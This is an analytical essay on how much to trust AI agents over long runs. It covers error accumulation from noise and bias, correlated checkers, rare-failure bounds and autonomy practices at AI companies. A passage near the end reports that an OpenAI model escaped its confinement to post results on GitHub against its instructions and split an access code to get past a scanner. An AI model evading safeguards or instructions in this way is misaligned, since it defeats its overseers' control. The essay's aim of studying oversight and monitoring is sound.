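| 1% | 1% | 31% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 30% | 65% |

A more accurate checker misses a smaller share of the errors if they are independent, but if they are correlated, that share never falls below $r$, however accurate both models become. Better models still make fewer errors in total, but little of that improvement comes from the check.

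The charity could measure this correlation directly by having the agent and the checker judge the same 1,000 decisions. Neither would see the other's verdict, because an earlier verdict can influence a later one. The trustees would then discuss each case and decide the right answer. If the agent got 100 decisions wrong and a checker with the same error rate repeated 37 of those errors, the correlation would be about 0.3, give or take 0.05. Ideally, one group of trustees would grade the agent and another would grade the checker, since a single group's mistakes would inflate the correlation, as in the résumé test.

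The charity could also use the test with famous and obscure names to choose a checker that doesn't share the agent's preference for fame. It would run the test on several candidates and pick the one whose scores changed least.

This approach works only for errors common enough to count. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that when failures are extremely rare, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently. If the agent makes one disastrous misjudgment in 100,000 decisions, the trustees would have to grade about ten million decisions to find a hundred such misjudgments. They could instead rely on general reasons for expecting the checker to make different mistakes, but Butler and Finelli consider such arguments too weak to justify assuming independence.

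## How far to trust an agent as runs get longer

When checks can't remove every error, the people overseeing an agent can still limit how much error builds up before someone reviews its work. The right limit depends on the kind of errors the agent makes.

The invented agent from earlier misplaces about £1,000 at random in each decision and also favours famous names by £10. In this example, the trustees can accept up to £100,000 of misdirected money. In thousands of pounds, the scatter is $s = 1$, the bias is $m = 0.01$ and the tolerance is $L = 100$.

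### The longest run each model allows

Over $n$ decisions, independent noise typically adds up to $s\sqrt{n}$. To keep about 95% of runs within the tolerance, the trustees can require that two standard deviations fit inside it, so that $2s\sqrt{n} \le L$. A bias adds up to $mn$. The longest runs they can allow are therefore

$$n_{\text{noise}} = \left(\frac{L}{2s}\right)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad n_{\text{bias}} = \frac{L}{m}.$$

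This agent could make up to 2,500 decisions if it had only noise, or 10,000 if it had only bias. It has both, so $mn + 2s\sqrt{n}$ has to stay within $L$, which limits it to about 1,716 decisions.

| Tolerance | Noise alone | Bias alone | Noise and bias | Noise with a within-run correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 1,716 | 453 |
| £200,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,359 | 952 |
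| £400,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 15,279 | 1,951 |
| £1,000,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 | 53,668 | 4,951 |

Doubling the tolerance allows four times as many decisions under noise but only twice as many under bias. Beyond 40,000 decisions, bias is a tighter limit than noise.

The agent in the last column has no bias, yet its limits grow almost in proportion to the tolerance, as they do under bias. Trustees who wrongly assume its errors are independent would let it run more than five times too long at the lowest tolerance and about fifty times too long at the highest.

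These limits apply to the total error at the end of the run. Noise alone will take about 9% of runs over the tolerance at some point, although only about 5% finish over it. The higher figure matters if exceeding the tolerance even briefly does harm.

### How much record a long run needs

The trustees can measure the scatter quickly, but they may not know the bias. Suppose they grade $N$ independent decisions and see no lean in either direction. The average error still has an uncertainty of $s/\sqrt{N}$, so they can't distinguish a bias smaller than about $2s/\sqrt{N}$ from zero. Over a run of $n$ decisions, an unseen bias of that size would add up to $2sn/\sqrt{N}$. To keep this within the tolerance, they need

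$$N \ge \left(\frac{2sn}{L}\right)^2 .$$

With a tolerance of £100,000, a run of 10,000 decisions requires 40,000 graded ones, and a run of 100,000 requires four million. A run ten times as long needs a record a hundred times as long. (The formula covers only the bias. Noise over 10,000 decisions typically comes to £100,000 by itself, so the trustees would need a separate allowance for it.)

The trustees could also extend the runs in stages. In this example, a record of $N$ graded decisions supports a run of $50\sqrt{N}$, so 2,500 graded decisions support a run of 2,500. If the trustees grade that whole run too and find no bias, the record grows to 5,000 and the next run can have about 3,500 decisions. The one after it can have about 4,600. Each fully graded run allows the next to be a little over 1,000 decisions longer. Doubling the length after every good run would soon make the runs longer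 than the record supports.

### Rare failures and the 3/N bound

Some failures, such as publishing an applicant's medical history, are too serious to average. If an agent has a probability $p$ of such a failure at each step, and steps are independent, it completes $N$ steps without one with probability $(1-p)^N$. That probability is about 5% when $p$ is $3/N$, so after 10,000 clean steps the trustees can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 per step.

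At that rate, another 10,000 steps would contain three failures on average and at least one with 95% probability. To show that a run has at most a 5% chance of failure, the trustees need 59 runs of the same length without a failure. Showing that the chance is at most 1% takes 299. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) similarly estimates that a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

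Extreme reliability requirements would take too long a failure-free record to demonstrate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the $3/N$ rule, a single system would have to run for about 340,000 years without such a failure to show that it meets this requirement.

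As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the bound means that if the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a belief about the rate formed before testing.

The choice of starting belief matters. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, $N$ clean steps give about a 50% chance that the next $N$ will be clean too. Another standard "neutral" starting belief, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1, gives about 71%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such starting beliefs can give conflicting advice and that cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions later. For example, an agent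 with 100 clean runs has an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate, while one that failed in 10 of 1,000 runs has an upper bound of about 1.7%. Someone who simply chose the agent with the smaller bound would pick the one known to be faulty.

Engineers have argued for extending trust in stages, which takes much less evidence at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers a new type of aircraft with perhaps 1,000 test flights, although the fleet may eventually make hundreds of millions. Regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then supply evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping".

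The aircraft argument also relies on evidence that the software may contain no faults. If the engineers start out 90% sure that it has none, 1,000 clean flights leave them over 99.9% sure that the next 1,000 will be clean, even if they have no idea how often faulty software would fail. Nobody can claim a 90% chance that a language model is free of value errors, so the trustees have to rely much more on the record.

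### When a clean record is weaker than it looks

Both calculations assume independent steps. If errors within a run are correlated, each additional graded decision from that run adds less information. The table compares two ways of collecting 40,000 graded decisions when the within-run correlation is 0.01.

| Record | Equivalent number of independent decisions | Smallest bias the trustees can see |
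|---|---|---|
| 400 runs of 100 decisions | 20,100 | £14 |
| 4 runs of 10,000 decisions | 396 | £100 |

Many short runs reveal more about an agent's general bias than a few long ones, but if each run stops after a hundred decisions, they don't show what happens later. An agent that copies its own precedents might look balanced in every short run and still drift in a longer one.

Clustering also weakens the bound on rare failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons failures may cluster. A failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make more failures likely, the inputs may stay for a while in a range the software handles badly, or conditions may become steadily more stressful. For an agent, the corrupted state could be its notes.

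Suppose an agent fails on 10% of steps in the long run, but its failures come in unbroken stretches averaging 10,000 steps. It has about an 81% chance of completing its first 10,000 steps without a failure. After such a run, the $3/N$ rule would put its failure rate below 0.03%.

Salako and Zhao find that in some cases a system with no failures on record deserves less confidence than one with a few. This is probably because a spotless record could mean either that failures are rare or that they come in long stretches that haven't begun. A few isolated failures make the second possibility less plausible. They also find that when assessors start with too little confidence in a system, good test results can eventually lower that confidence further. But assuming independence isn't always too optimistic, and they identify conditions under which it does little harm.

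The trustees can avoid the problem of clustering within runs by counting whole runs instead of steps. The 59 clean runs support the same conclusion no matter how the steps within each run are related, as long as the runs are independent of each other and similar to future runs in length and content.

Run length matters because an agent may behave differently late in a run than early on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and recommends tests that match the length of real use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also recommends testing agents on complete tasks, including some with ambiguous instructions and tools that partly fail.

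If the trustees have graded only short runs, they might count those runs as partial evidence about longer ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) takes a similar approach to self-driving cars that move to a new environment, combining new evidence with a weighted amount of the old. If the trustees counted each early step as a tenth of a late one, 10,000 clean early steps would count as 1,000 clean late ones. But someone has to justify the weight of one tenth, and the results of short runs can't do that.

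Testers can also mislead themselves by choosing when to stop. Suppose a charity waits for 300 clean runs in a row and restarts the count after every failure, without changing the agent. An agent that fails in 1% of runs will pass after about 1,900 runs on average, although the test seems to show that its failure rate is below 1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The bound remains valid when developers look at the results after every session and stop whenever they like.

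The basic version assumes that test sessions are independent and come from the same mixture of tasks as real use. Li and colleagues also extend it to cases where the tasks differ in a known way and where automatic graders make mistakes. On records of real coding sessions, it gave tighter bounds than simpler methods. Rabanser and colleagues are more sceptical about applying classical reliability formulas to agents, because the tasks and surroundings keep changing and people don't agree on what counts as a failure.

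Fixing the faults that tests reveal brings diminishing returns. In data Littlewood and Strigini report from a command-and-control system, almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that cause the most frequent failures early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. Similarly, the trustees might correct an agent's preference for fame in the first month but take years to notice a mistake that affects only hospices.

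How much a run of clean steps shows depends on how well the graders detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting its report that it found none. If graders miss 65% of failures, the bound rises from $3/N$ to about $8.6/N$. If they share the agent's values, they may miss all failures of one kind, and then no number of clean steps gives a bound. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that as computers made mass testing easy, doubts about the test set-up and the judge of correctness became more important. The same is likely to happen with agents, because running another thousand simulated months is much easier than deciding how much fame should count.

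### What a check resets

A check that finds and reverses all the accumulated error resets the total to zero. The limit on run length then applies to the decisions between checks, so the charity's agent could work indefinitely with a check every 1,716 decisions.

If the checker shares the agent's bias, it can remove the noise, but the error from the bias keeps accumulating at the same rate. The limit of 10,000 decisions then applies to the whole project, however many checks the charity adds. A checker that shares £8 of the £10 preference for fame extends the limit only to 12,500 decisions.

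A check often can't reverse anything, because the charity has already paid the grants. It can still help by restarting the agent with its instructions but without its notes and precedents. The next table shows the totals after 10,000 decisions when errors in the same run have a correlation of 0.01.

| Fresh start | Typical total from scatter | Total from bias |
|---|---|---|
| Never | £1,005,000 | £100,000 |
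| Every 1,000 decisions | £332,000 | £100,000 |
| Every 100 decisions | £141,000 | £100,000 |

Fresh starts remove most of the accumulated scatter without recovering any grants, because each stretch develops its own quirk and the quirks partly cancel. They don't reduce the bias, and they don't help if the quirk comes from something every stretch shares, such as an ambiguous instruction. The trustees would also have to decide which precedents the agent should keep.

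How often to check depends on the cost of checking as well as the risk. Suppose that in each decision there is a probability $h$ that the agent adopts a mistaken precedent, which then costs $d$ per decision until someone finds it. With a check every $K$ decisions, such a precedent lasts for about $K/2$ decisions on average. If each check costs $C$, the cheapest interval is about

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{hd}} .$$

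For example, if a check costs £50 and one decision in 1,000 sets a mistaken precedent that costs £10 each time it is followed, the charity should check every 100 decisions. If a better agent sets such precedents only a quarter as often, the interval only doubles, to 200, so the trustees should relax their checks more slowly than the agent improves.

### A run that has gone well so far

A declining hazard seems to justify leaving alone a run that has gone well so far. Hamilton (2026) summarises the idea as "if you haven't failed yet, you probably won't". The hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a shape of 0.6 has a 50% chance of getting through its first 10 hours. Its chance of getting through the next 10 is 70% after 10 successful hours and 80% after 40.

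This reasoning can be sound even if the agent never becomes more reliable. The agent may have survived so far because the task is easy or the run began with a good plan. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks lasting from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, one success on an unknown task raises its chance of success on a repeat of that task from 50% to 83%, but leaves its chance on a different task at 50%.

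So the trustees have some reason to let the agent finish a batch that is going well, but much less reason to give it a different batch. Hamilton takes the declining hazard as a sign that agents get better over time, but METR's data can't show this. Hamilton also warns that length and difficulty are hard to separate in these data. Telling the competing curves apart at very high reliability would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

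The inference also fails for errors that don't look like failures. After 8,000 decisions without a visible problem, the charity's biased agent has misdirected £80,000, most of the £100,000 tolerance. However smooth a long run looks, it becomes more dangerous as it continues if the agent has a constant bias or has built up a lopsided set of precedents over those 8,000 decisions.

Even when failures are visible, the last stage of a task may carry different risks from the earlier ones. An agent that has scored applications safely for three weeks hasn't yet shown that it can safely write the rejection letters or make the payments.

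### Many runs at once

Limiting the number of decisions in each run isn't enough when many copies work in parallel. Suppose 10,000 charities each use a copy of the agent for 1,000 decisions. Every run stays well within the limit of 1,716, and each charity misdirects only £10,000 through bias. Over all ten million decisions, independent noise typically adds up to about £3 million. If the within-run correlation is 0.01, the errors specific to each run add up to about £10 million. The shared bias misdirects £100 million, all in favour of famous organisations.

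No single charity could detect this shared bias from its own records, but someone who sees every charity's records could. Decisions from different runs are close to independent if the copies don't communicate, so grading one decision from each of 40,000 runs gives the full 40,000-decision record. The company that supplies the agent is therefore much better placed than any customer to find a shared bias, if customers let it see their decisions and it has an independent way to grade them.

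Parallel use also exposes rare failures. If an agent fails in one run out of 100,000, a test of 3,000 runs will almost certainly show no failures, but a company that serves 100,000 runs a day should expect about one failure a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the risk among far more queries. This can reveal a risk before the behaviour has appeared, but it assumes that future queries resemble those in the test.

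### How companies grant autonomy now

In practice, people extend trust gradually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest 0.1% of these turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

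New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

This way of working suits errors that users can see as they happen. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). If an agent has a preference worth £10 per decision, no single decision looks wrong, so a user wouldn't know when to interrupt and wouldn't find the preference even by approving every step. Someone would have to compare many decisions together to find it.

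Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This helps when the agent recognises that a choice is unclear. But an agent that consistently overrates fame may not see its choices as unclear, so it may not stop to ask.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is good evidence that the models improved at programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. It is weaker evidence about their values, partly because Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic notes that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where work can be much harder to check. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic,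 2026) acknowledges that less oversight leaves agents more room to misread what users want.

One low-effort precaution is to have a person approve irreversible actions in advance. About 0.8% of the agent actions Anthropic sampled from its customers' software appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,716 actions would need about 14 approvals. A run for a charity that mostly sends letters and money would need many more.

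OpenAI treats the errors within a run as connected. During limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. In one case, the model was supposed to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public project it was working on said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the system that confined it, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked an access code, so the model split the code in two and rejoined the halves while the program was running. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not.

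OpenAI suspended access, turned the incidents into tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When the company replayed situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the following weeks.

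This approach fits errors that acquire a direction during a run, since reading the whole run can reveal a plan that no single action shows. But the replays tested the safeguards on incidents OpenAI already knew about, so they are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure. The monitor also looks for actions that break a user's rules or a safety limit, and the charity's agent could favour famous applicants all month without breaking either.

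METR warns against using its time horizons to decide how long an agent may run. A horizon measures how long a task takes a skilled person, who is usually much slower than the agent, and the agent succeeds at tasks of that length only 50% of the time. In its January note, METR says some work needs a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to check.

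The measurements are uncertain too. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models approached the limits of its tasks. Horizons also vary by type of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

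The main difficulty for the charity is that METR's time horizon counts successes without recording the direction of errors, so it can't show whether 400 small scoring errors would add up as bias or cancel as noise. Scoring 400 applications is also mostly a short task done 400 times, and METR doesn't treat 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task.

The trustees therefore need different rules for different kinds of error:

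| Model | Permitted run length | Value of a clean record | Value of checks | Value of a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Grows with the square of the tolerance | High: a short record is enough to measure the scatter | A check that reverses errors restarts the count | High if its errors are independent of the agent's |
| Steady bias | Grows in proportion to the tolerance | Low for long runs: ten times the length needs a hundred times the record | High if the checker doesn't share the bias, otherwise none | High only if its bias is different |
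| Random errors that acquire a direction | Grows roughly in proportion to the tolerance once the direction is set | Depends on the number of complete runs, including their late stages | High early on; a fresh start helps even when nobody can reverse the errors | High if it works without the agent's notes and past decisions |
| Rare, irreversible failures | The acceptable chance of failure divided by the failure rate per step | Limits the rate to about $3/N$ after $N$ independent clean steps | High only before the action | High if it fails on different cases |
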